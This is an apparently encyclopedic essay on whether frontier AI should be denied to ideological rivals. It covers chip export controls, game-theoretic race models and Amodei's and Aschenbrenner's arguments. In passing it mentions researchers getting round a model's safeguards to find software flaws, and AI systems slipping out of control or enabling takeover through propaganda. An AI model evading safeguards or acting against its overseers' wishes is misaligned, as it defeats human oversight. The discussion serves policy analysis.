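# Ideological adversaries and the question of who should be denied advanced AI

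## What it means to deny an actor advanced AI

In AI policy, denial means deliberately keeping an actor from obtaining, running or building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments do this mainly by restricting computer chip sales, and AI companies do it by turning customers away. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and several American AI companies refuse to serve Chinese customers.

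Supporters of denying an actor advanced AI often point to the actor's values. They argue that a dictatorship or a violent movement would do terrible things with the technology, so nobody should let it have it. Others would deny the same actor simply because it is a competitor. Some people think no one should have the most powerful systems yet, a position that hardly depends on the adversary's beliefs.

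### What a denier can withhold

To train a frontier model, developers buy or rent many thousands of specialised chips, house them in data centres and run them for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The chips and data centres together are usually called compute. The finished numbers, called weights, fit in a set of files, which the developer usually keeps on its own servers while selling access to the model over the internet.

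Chips are the best-known point of control. An export control is a legal rule that forbids the sale of a good or service to certain destinations, users or uses, or requires a licence for it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls on AI chips. These controls vary in strictness. Until January 2026, the bureau presumed it would deny applications to sell the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. Governments can also control the machines that make chips. The South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK hynix now depend on annual licences for shipments of these machines, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a commentary by the data-centre contractor Introl.

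A customer who cannot buy chips may still rent them, from a data centre in some third country, and never take delivery of anything. The United States moved against this in November 2026 with a rule on remote computing, which it announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

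Denying an actor access to a hosted model is much easier than denying it a model whose weights it already has. A company can cut off an online customer within minutes, but someone who has copied the weights can run the model on private hardware and remove its safeguards, and nobody can revoke the copy. Once a developer publishes the weights, making an open-weight model, it can no longer deny that model to anyone. A company can also withhold particular abilities without refusing a customer altogether. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page from late 2026, Mythos and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying system. Vetted security teams and life scientists can get Mythos, while the public gets a version with safeguards that limit it in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology.

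Private firms do much of the work of applying the rules that states write. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the November rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. AI companies also go further than the law requires through their terms of service.

The denied party may be a whole country, and the November rule covers more than twenty that are under American arms embargoes. It may also be a firm, because of who owns it, or an armed group with no territory. Such a group is hard to name on a licence, and secure weights and customer checks matter more against it. The denied party can also be an individual. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, access to two new models, Claude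 Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order also covered the company's own foreign employees. A note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June.

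### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set the case for denial out in full. With its steps made explicit, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Frontier AI gives great power to whoever holds it.
2. This actor would use that power badly.
3. Denial is feasible: it would keep the technology from the actor, or delay it for long enough to matter.
4. The costs of denial are smaller than the harm it averts.
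5. The denier deserves trust with what it keeps.

If all five premises hold, there is a good case for denying the actor frontier AI. Only premise 2 is directly about the recipient's conduct, and so about its values. Premise 4 depends on those values indirectly, because denial averts more harm when the recipient is worse. Premise 1 is about the technology. Premise 3 depends on supply chains, smugglers, spies and the skill of the recipient's engineers, and premise 5 depends on the denier's character and institutions. Someone can therefore be right about an adversary's values and still be wrong to favour denial, because another premise may fail.

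Even premise 2 does not have to rest on values, because an actor can be dangerous through carelessness. A well-meaning government might let thieves copy its weights. It might also rush a system into use and suffer a loss of control, in which the system acts against everyone's wishes, including its owner's.

A little notation shows how the parts fit together. Let H be the extra harm to expect if the actor gets the technology, and p the amount by which denial lowers the chance that it does. Let C stand for the costs of denial, such as lost trade, retaliation and a more hostile race, and D for the extra harm the denier might do with a lead that nobody can challenge. Denial is then worthwhile when

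p × H > C + D

The recipient's values enter the inequality mainly through H. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fanatical state would do 100 units of harm with frontier AI, but that denial would lower its chance of getting it by only 5 percentage points. Denial would then avert 5 units of expected harm. A milder rival might do only 20 units of harm, but depend so heavily on imported chips that denial would lower its chance by 50 points and avert 10 units. On these numbers, the milder rival is the better target for denial. The technology's power affects both sides of the inequality, because a more capable model increases the harm to fear from both the recipient (H) and a denier without rivals (D).

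### Three kinds of case

To test whether a reason given for denying an actor advanced AI depends on the actor's aims, we can ask whether the reason would still hold if those aims changed but the actor's size, wealth and technical skill stayed the same.

A value-based case for denial rests on what the actor wants, so it would fail if the actor's values changed. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) makes largely this kind of case. The company already refused service in China and some other places, and in September 2025 it extended the refusal to any firm more than half owned by companies based in those places, wherever the firm operates. Its main reason was that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to hand over data or help intelligence services, whatever the companies' employees would prefer. The values at issue are therefore the government's,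 and reforming the government would remove most of the objection. Anthropic's other objection would remain, which is that such firms could use its models for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so compete with American companies.

That complaint is position-based, meaning that it applies to an actor because the actor is a rival. The American ban on selling China the most advanced chips is a larger example. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, described its purpose as keeping an edge in a contest for predominance in AI. A democratic China with the same economy would still be in that contest. Purely position-based cases are probably rarer than they look, though, because governments decide which countries count as rivals partly by how those countries govern themselves. The United States, for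 example, worries much less about a strong Japan than about a strong China.

In a universal case, no one should have the technology yet, whatever their aims. The nearest recent example is from April 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, some in every major operating system, and the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare, as the programmer Willison (2026) reported. A strictly universal ban would apply to everyone, including the developer, but Anthropic kept the model and gave it to selected partners so that they could find and repair flaws.

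In practice, governments often mix these grounds, and the restriction a government chooses may not match its reason for imposing one. Before the June order, officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. That concern about the model's capability applies to any user, but the order restricted access by nationality, so a Danish hospital engineer would lose access while an American fraudster kept it.

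### Ideology, regime and fanaticism

Arguments from values use four words that people tend to confuse. The broadest is "ideology". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025) records senses that range from a comprehensive worldview to false beliefs that support illegitimate power, and finds that nearly all current uses concern partiality, partisanship or both. Some senses are pejorative, but a descriptive one is safer for judging who should have AI. In this sense, an ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how society ought to work. Liberal democrats have one, and so did Martin Luther King, whose views were radical for the time but who stayed open to evidence and opposed violence. Calling a state an ideological adversary means that its beliefs conflict with one's own, which does not establish whether it is dangerous.

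An authoritarian government concentrates power in a leader or party that voters cannot remove through free elections. It may have very little ideology. In *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*, the political scientists Linz and Stepan used Spain under Francisco Franco as their model case. His regime tolerated some independent social and economic life, exercised power within fairly predictable limits and had no elaborate doctrine.

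A totalitarian government is authoritarian and also seeks ideological control over nearly all of life. As Linz and Stepan describe it, such a government has eliminated almost every independent party, business and association, drafts the population into its own organisations, and justifies its policies by the utopia it promises. North Korea comes close to this description, but Franco's Spain did not. The difference matters because the authoritarian category is so wide. Using yearly ratings of political rights and civil liberties, Linz and Stepan counted 125 countries that were not established democracies between 1978 and 1987. Only nine had the worst possible scores throughout, which left 116 under the label "authoritarian". They thought this far too crude and proposed extra types, including a "post-totalitarian" one for places like Hungary in the 1980s, where the party still ruled but much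 of the old control had gone. A policy of denying AI to authoritarian states would also cover governments that have little in common.

Fanaticism is a way of thinking that can exist with or without a government. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it, regardless of ideology, by three traits: absolute certainty, the division of humanity into a good camp and an evil one, and readiness to use any means. Adolf Hitler displayed all three in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, almost a decade before he took power. China since Mao Zedong has been authoritarian and has enforced ideological conformity, but the essay classes its leadership as pragmatic technocrats, far from truly fanatical. The authors admit that they are not experts on China and that reasonable observers will disagree.

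### How the argument entered AI policy

American chip controls were already in force when Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, but the essay was an early and unusually complete statement of why the United States should keep frontier AI from its adversaries. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI until the company fired him. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched the 165-page work alongside an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, so he had a financial stake in the future he described.

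The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* addresses all five premises, though not equally well. On power, Aschenbrenner's model is the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed much of the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, probably even against a nuclear-armed opponent. This is a forecast, and better military technology does not decide every war. The United States had that advantage in Afghanistan, but left in 2021 with the Taliban back in power.

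On misuse, he argues that a dictator with obedient robotic soldiers and police would no longer need to fear a coup or a revolt, and that the dictatorship could become permanent. He concedes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right, and free societies can correct their mistakes. His objection to authoritarian rule is therefore as much about institutions as about beliefs, and does not rest simply on the West having better values.

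He thought denial would fail if things continued as they were in 2024. China could probably make adequate chips, could build power stations faster than the United States, and could steal the key algorithms or the weights themselves from poorly guarded American laboratories. He therefore called for companies to lock down their laboratories and to build their largest data centres in the United States, not in "dictatorships that offer easy money".

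Much of his argument about the downsides depends on the actors' positions in the race. He says neither side can risk pausing for safety in a close race, whereas a two-year lead would let the front-runner slow down at the dangerous moments. This would be true whoever came second. He dismisses an early arms control treaty as fanciful and proposes instead that the United States first secure its lead and then offer China a settlement: non-interference and shared benefits in return for rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

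The claim that the denier can be trusted gets the least support. *Situational Awareness* warns that superintelligence would let its holders crush dissent and that anyone would find this a "terrible temptation". Aschenbrenner responds with the hope that Americans will rely on the wisdom of the framers of their constitution, but he names no new check on the government or companies that would hold the technology.

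*Against Aschenbrenner* objects that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to create the dangerous world it describes. If so, a rival that hears it must lose the race has more reason to compete, a drawback that Aschenbrenner left out and that premise 4 has to take into account.

The argument has since appeared in milder forms, including the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI and keep key inputs from its adversaries. Official language also drew on values, but it is hard to say how much Aschenbrenner influenced policy because some controls predate his essay. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American rule of January 2025 aimed to keep advanced AI from "malicious actors" while letting buyers who accepted safety and security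 conditions obtain it. Officials can check whether a buyer has met security conditions far more easily than whether it is malicious.

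## How much the recipient's values matter in a race

A judgement about a rival's values determines how much harm to expect if that rival gets frontier AI. When two developers are racing, it also affects how much danger each should accept to finish first. Game-theoretic models of such races help to separate the effect of values from the effect of being ahead or behind.

### A model of enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Most later models start from this one. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 −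 s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. A disaster gives everyone 0. Here e stands for enmity, or how bad the team thinks that rival's victory would be. The team does not care who wins if e = 0, and considers a safe victory by the rival as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one leads by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Overtaking would therefore give the laggard an expected payoff of about s − Δ, while letting the leader win would give it s(1 − e). The two options are equal when

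s − Δ = s(1 − e), which simplifies to s = Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the laggard would not gain by cutting corners and overtaking. That level is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With the same technology and a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is 80% when enmity (e) is 1, 60% when it is 0.5 and zero when it is 0.2. If each team's capability is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, making the lead random, the paper's formulas give an average risk of about 67%, 42% and 19% at those levels of enmity. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The model measures the lead (Δ) on the same scale as safety, so an American lead over China measured in months cannot be used directly in the formula.

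Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the e in this derivation is the laggard's. The leader takes risks because the laggard dreads losing to it. A government that is ahead and considering denial usually asks how bad its rival's values are. In this model, it should also ask how bad the rival thinks the government's values are.

Enmity can also have causes other than values. A country may dread coming second to a decent rival because it would lose markets or bargaining power. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe the stakes in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* without mentioning the rival's character. In their model, the country that comes second still gains something because it can adopt the technology once the other has built it. Cooperation in the model becomes more stable when the perceived danger exceeds the advantage of being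 first. A position-based case for denial can therefore produce a high e as easily as a value-based one.

### Denial can widen the lead and raise enmity

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be applied to denial, although they did not write about it. If chip controls slow the laggard, they increase Δ, which lets the leader be more careful. They may also increase e, because a country that has lost access to an important technology has new reason to fear the country that cut it off.

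With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster is 60%. If denial widens the lead to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the risk falls to 40%. If enmity also rises to 0.9, the risk is about 67%, higher than it was without denial. Denial increases the lead by half in this example, so it increases the risk if it also raises enmity by more than half, to above 0.75.

Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead would let the front-runner slow down is only about the size of the lead, Δ. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that talk of a struggle for survival makes the struggle worse, which is a point about enmity, e. Both can be right, and the formula does not determine which effect is larger for a particular control. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies and merging projects, which are close to the opposite of denial.

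### A hostile rival who is behind

In this model, a bigger lead never makes a race more dangerous. This result depends on two assumptions that Emery, Park and Trager (2022) call extreme in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One is that the tiniest advantage in score decides the winner. The other is that only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, although in reality a loser's unsafe system could also do great harm. When Emery and colleagues relaxed both assumptions, enmity still made races riskier. It raised the risk most where a small advantage nearly settled the outcome, and where the losers' precautions mattered more to everyone's safety.

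In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), either side can finish first. Two states learn about a dangerous technology, moving up through three levels of knowledge by chance. At any point a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build. A state that has reached the second level can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The technology is completely safe only at the top level. A state that loses the race suffers a harm of *e*, which is always less than the harm from a disaster.

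Raising enmity in this model either increases the risk of disaster or has no effect, whereas most of the other quantities can push the risk either way, depending on the rest. In the paper's example, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to get a new weapon before America does, but Russia might.

The laggard's hostility and the quality of its technology determine whether the race is safer with the laggard close behind or far behind. When enmity is moderate, a laggard prefers to wait, and the danger grows once it catches up and both sides start deploying. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology has a decent chance of working, it deploys at once without understanding what it has. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can then get the same performance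 more safely. The result depends roughly on enmity multiplied by the chance that the laggard's technology works, so a very hostile laggard with no chance of success adds little danger.

This complicates the case for denying advanced AI to a hostile state, because controls that slow the state down but leave it in contention may put it in the position where it is most inclined to gamble. Stafford and colleagues say that outside countries might make the world safer by helping the laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against treating this as general advice, since it may work better to reduce the enmity or to dissuade both sides from deploying.

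They also found that safer technology can increase the overall risk, because it can lead states to deploy systems they would otherwise have left alone. This is less likely when enmity is high, because the states are already prepared to deploy, so making their systems safer reduces the risk. Hostility can therefore strengthen the case for giving a rival safety research, even though it also makes a government want to withhold powerful models from that rival.

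### An experiment on falling behind

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in races like these. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which took them one step forward, and unsafe development, which took them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

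The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2 but could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers analysed 338 players in 172 pairs. On average, players chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that each person's general appetite for risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

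The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just played unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to turn to unsafe development, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. It was barely statistically significant when they adjusted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113).

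The players were anonymous strangers competing for a couple of pounds, and none had reason to think the other's victory would be bad for the world. They still chose the unsafe option more than half the time, so competition can evidently produce risky behaviour without a clash of values. The experiment does not show how much more risk people would take against someone they feared, because the researchers did not vary how hostile players felt towards their opponents. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would hurt the loser too.

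### How much danger a rival's values can justify

A government that fears its rival's values must decide how much extra danger to accept for a better chance of winning. The payoffs in the Armstrong model give a simple way to work this out. Let d be the probability of catastrophe and w the chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Winning is worth 1 and a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − e, so the expected value of a policy is

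(1 − d) × (1 − (1 − w)e)

In an invented case, a cautious policy has a 60% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe. Racing raises the chance of winning to 90%, but also raises the risk of catastrophe to d. At an enmity level of e = 0.5, caution is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and racing is worth (1 − d) × 0.95, so racing is better if d is below 24.2%. The table gives this limit for other levels of enmity, and for a second case in which racing improves the chance of winning only slightly.

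| Enmity (e) | Highest risk worth accepting if racing lifts w from 0.6 to 0.9 | Highest risk worth accepting if racing lifts w from 0.6 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 40% | 16.9% |

In the first case, values matter a great deal. Someone who thinks the rival's victory would be mildly regrettable should not accept a risk much above 10%, while someone who thinks it would be as bad as catastrophe should accept up to 40%. Two officials could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. By this arithmetic, tolerating such a risk could be rational.

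In the second case, even the worst possible opinion of the rival justifies less than seven extra percentage points of risk. The formula multiplies enmity by the chance of losing, so a harsh judgement of the rival has little effect if racing barely changes who wins. Enmity also matters less as catastrophe becomes more likely. The physicist Max Tegmark's claim that it does not matter who wins is the extreme case, with d close to 1.

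Armstrong and colleagues set aside values of e above 1, which would mean that a team preferred disaster to its rival's victory. Some people may have that preference when the rival is a fanatical regime. At e = 1.5, the limit in the first case would rise to about 58%.

These limits apply only if racing adds danger. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race already under way, in which a catastrophe would ruin both sides no matter who caused it. Each side's loss from a catastrophe is then the same whether it goes first or waits, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. Likewise, in the formula above, if d is the same under both policies, any enmity above zero favours racing. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe would not deter the racers, and proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment or giving the loser a share of the prize. Sharing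 the prize would lower e without changing anyone's values.

Tan's conclusion weakens if one side's restraint would make disaster less likely, because the risk then no longer cancels out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms decide how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In that model, a race can go on for ever when the risk is low, but not when it is high.

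### Whether a rival's values can prevent a pause

Both sides might also agree to pause. A post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that whether such a pause is stable does not depend on how bad losing would be. If the rival has really stopped, a country that builds alone cannot lose the race, so it faces only victory or catastrophe. It should keep to the pause if catastrophe is likely enough. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough, whatever they think of the rival.

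Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a different answer because they define a pause differently. In their model, a pausing state puts safety first, but one side still eventually wins. Because a state can still lose, it matters how bad losing would be. They call this the winner's advantage, W, which includes hostility between the states and factors such as how quickly victory brings military power. They also let the harm from catastrophe, C, exceed the value of winning, and assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

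Roussel and colleagues' formulas give thresholds for when pausing is better than racing, here calculated for two equally capable states with the low technological uncertainty of the paper's first example. If the rival pauses and W = 1, a state does better to pause too once C is at least 1.6 times the value of a safe win. At W = 0.7, a ratio of 0.8 is enough. If the rival keeps racing, the ratio has to reach about 8.9 at W = 1, or 5.9 at W = 0.7, before the state does better to pause alone.

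The disagreement therefore depends on whether a pause would stop the rival from winning. If it would, and each side can verify that the other is complying, a state can keep to the pause even with a rival whose values it detests. But once a state suspects that its rival is still building, its fear of that rival's victory becomes a reason to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side does best to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.

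### What the models leave out

Enmity is a known number in these models, but a government has to guess it from speeches, past conduct and intelligence reports. Suppose the true figure in the first case of the table is 0.1 and officials believe it is 0.5. They might race at a 24% risk of catastrophe when they should have stopped at 12.7%, choosing a policy worth about 0.75 over one worth 0.86. The opposite mistake can lead to a similar loss. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A government that fears an imaginary weapon may attack to prevent it. Governments could misjudge a rival's intentions in the same way, and each side's preparations would then seem to confirm the other's fears.

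Most of these models also have only two players. In the Armstrong model, with full enmity, full information and capabilities spread between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five raises the average risk from 67% to 83%. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Denial might therefore reduce the danger by removing a competitor, whatever its values. It might also add a competitor if a country that had been content to buy foreign models decided it needed to build its own.

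The simpler models do not allow for bargaining. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that the pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, because both sides do better by keeping to it. A leader that has already decided to share nothing cannot offer such a deal.

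Finally, the models treat enmity as fixed, although governments and their aims can change within a few years. The Soviet Union had much the same nuclear arsenal under Mikhail Gorbachev in 1988 as under Yuri Andropov in 1983, but Western governments feared it far less. A country that takes ten years to build its own chip industry in response to an export control may have different rulers by the time it succeeds, and the control may have influenced who those rulers are.

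## Authoritarian rule and aggression abroad as grounds for denial

Governments judging how bad a rival's victory in AI would be often start with the rival's form of government. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the best-known case for this approach in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that democracies should keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments, above all the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because it could make their rule permanent and help them extend it. In May, Anthropic based a list of policies on much the same argument in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026).

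### How AI could entrench a dictatorship

Dictators depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. In Romania that December the army changed sides, and Nicolae Ceaușescu's government collapsed. But this restraint is unreliable. The Chinese authorities jailed Xu, and other commanders carried out the order.

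Amodei, like Aschenbrenner, thinks powerful AI would free rulers from relying on large numbers of people who might refuse orders. He imagines armed drones that could follow every citizen, and surveillance systems that could read a country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who have never said so. An AI companion that had known someone for years could reshape that person's opinions, and an AI strategist could advise the ruler on how to combine these tools. The ruler would then need only the few people who run the systems. AI models can also learn to refuse orders, but a dictator would presumably choose models that obey.

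Amodei also argues that the leading country's advantage may grow until no other country can catch up, because each generation of AI can help build the next. Defending against drones or cyberattacks would require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. Anthropic adds that a lead in AI would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and so become a general military lead. Amodei doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries left behind. AI might locate their submarines or disable the satellites that warn of a launch, or a takeover through propaganda might never present a clear moment for a nuclear response.

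Repression could become permanent even without conquest. Several powers with strong AI might deter one another while the autocracies among them repressed populations that had no comparable AI. Amodei therefore wants to prevent AI-backed autocracy whether or not it expands.

The part about a growing lead applies to any country that gets ahead, including a democracy. Only the part about repression is specific to authoritarian rule, and the claim that repression would become permanent is a forecast. Dictators mostly lose power to their own colleagues. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. Software that replaces policemen might stop an uprising, but it would protect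 a ruler against colleagues only if the ruler controlled it.

### Amodei's ranking

Amodei assesses actors by their access to AI, their existing political power and their history of repression. He lists four, in order of how much they worry him.

| Rank | Actor | Why he fears it | What he recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The CCP | It combines the second-strongest AI industry with autocratic rule and a working surveillance state | Sell it no chips, chip-making tools or data centres |
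| 2 | Democracies with leading AI industries | AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the usual checks | Arm them with AI, within limits |
| 3 | Other non-democracies with large data centres | They could seize the data centres and use the models running there | Be cautious about building very large ones there |
| 4 | AI companies | They control the models and may influence tens or hundreds of millions of users | Watch them and their ties to government closely |

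Amodei's ranking combines a judgement about values with a judgement about capability, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate harm. He regards North Korea as one of the more repressive states but worries less about it because it has no significant AI industry. If China became a democracy and kept its AI companies, it would presumably move to second place rather than leave the list. "Authoritarian" is therefore too simple a description of the actors he would deny advanced AI.

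### The entente strategy

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) had already described how democracies should use a lead. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) and then attacks it.

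Denial is only the first stage of this plan. Amodei expects chip controls to slow autocracies by a few years at most, because they will eventually make their own chips. Democracies could use those years to build AI more carefully, but that alone would not help people living under a dictatorship. If AI can make repression permanent, a short delay only postpones that outcome unless the regime changes or agrees to limits in the meantime. Protecting those people therefore depends on the later stages of the entente, which are much less certain than the chip controls.

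Amodei also raises the stronger position, without fully adopting it, that autocracy may become a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists, just as feudalism became unworkable after the Industrial Revolution. He also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. Anthropic is more conciliatory in its May paper, where it hopes for peaceful relations with China and supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety. But a Chinese leader who read both texts could reasonably conclude that losing the race would threaten the party's survival. In the Armstrong model, that fear counts as very high enmity, which makes the race riskier. Tegmark thinks the strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both sides will then cut corners on safety.

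The United States already leads a coalition of this general kind, called Pax Silica, which coordinates supply chains for AI and chips. Its membership does not closely follow the line between democracies and autocracies. According to CEPA, an American think tank on European affairs, Singapore takes part, while Canada and the European Union do not. One party has governed Singapore since 1959. CEPA also quotes the technology policy specialist Pablo Chavez, who sees a contradiction in the United States asking its partners to coordinate export controls while letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee.

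### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would make its models harder to copy. The company also wants the government to promote exports of American AI, which could bring it customers. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Other critics point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

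Anthropic's commercial interests do not make the argument wrong. Anthropic loses sales by refusing to serve Chinese-owned firms, and Amodei includes AI companies among the actors the public should fear. But the commercial reasons come from Anthropic's own position, so the case against authoritarian rule needs independent evidence.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Economists have studied whether AI strengthens authoritarian rule by looking at facial recognition, a much simpler technology than today's frontier models. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. A search of almost three million government contracts found 28,023 between facial-recognition firms and the police or other public security bodies. In one, a city police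 department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers compared changes across prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies' purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been reacting to it.

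Something else, such as a local slump, could still have caused both the unrest and the police purchases of facial recognition. To address this, the researchers used local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affected whether a protest broke out in a given area on days with protests elsewhere in China. Weather should not otherwise affect how much facial recognition the police buy, at least after controlling for local incomes and government revenue. Using only the unrest that the weather predicted, the researchers found a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

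It was harder to tell whether the systems worked, because the places with the most unrest buy the most equipment. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied weather that usually led to unrest, and found that it had less effect where the police had already built up more facial recognition. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools, banks and similar bodies made no such difference, which suggests that police use mattered.

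The study also partly supports Amodei's point about human enforcers. Agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer police, and a larger share of their new hires were skilled desk staff. Software was replacing some officers, but officers still had to make arrests. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu found that digital surveillance in Chinese counties was followed by more arrests of political activists, higher security spending and less provision of public goods. A government that can identify individual opponents may have less reason to win over everyone else.

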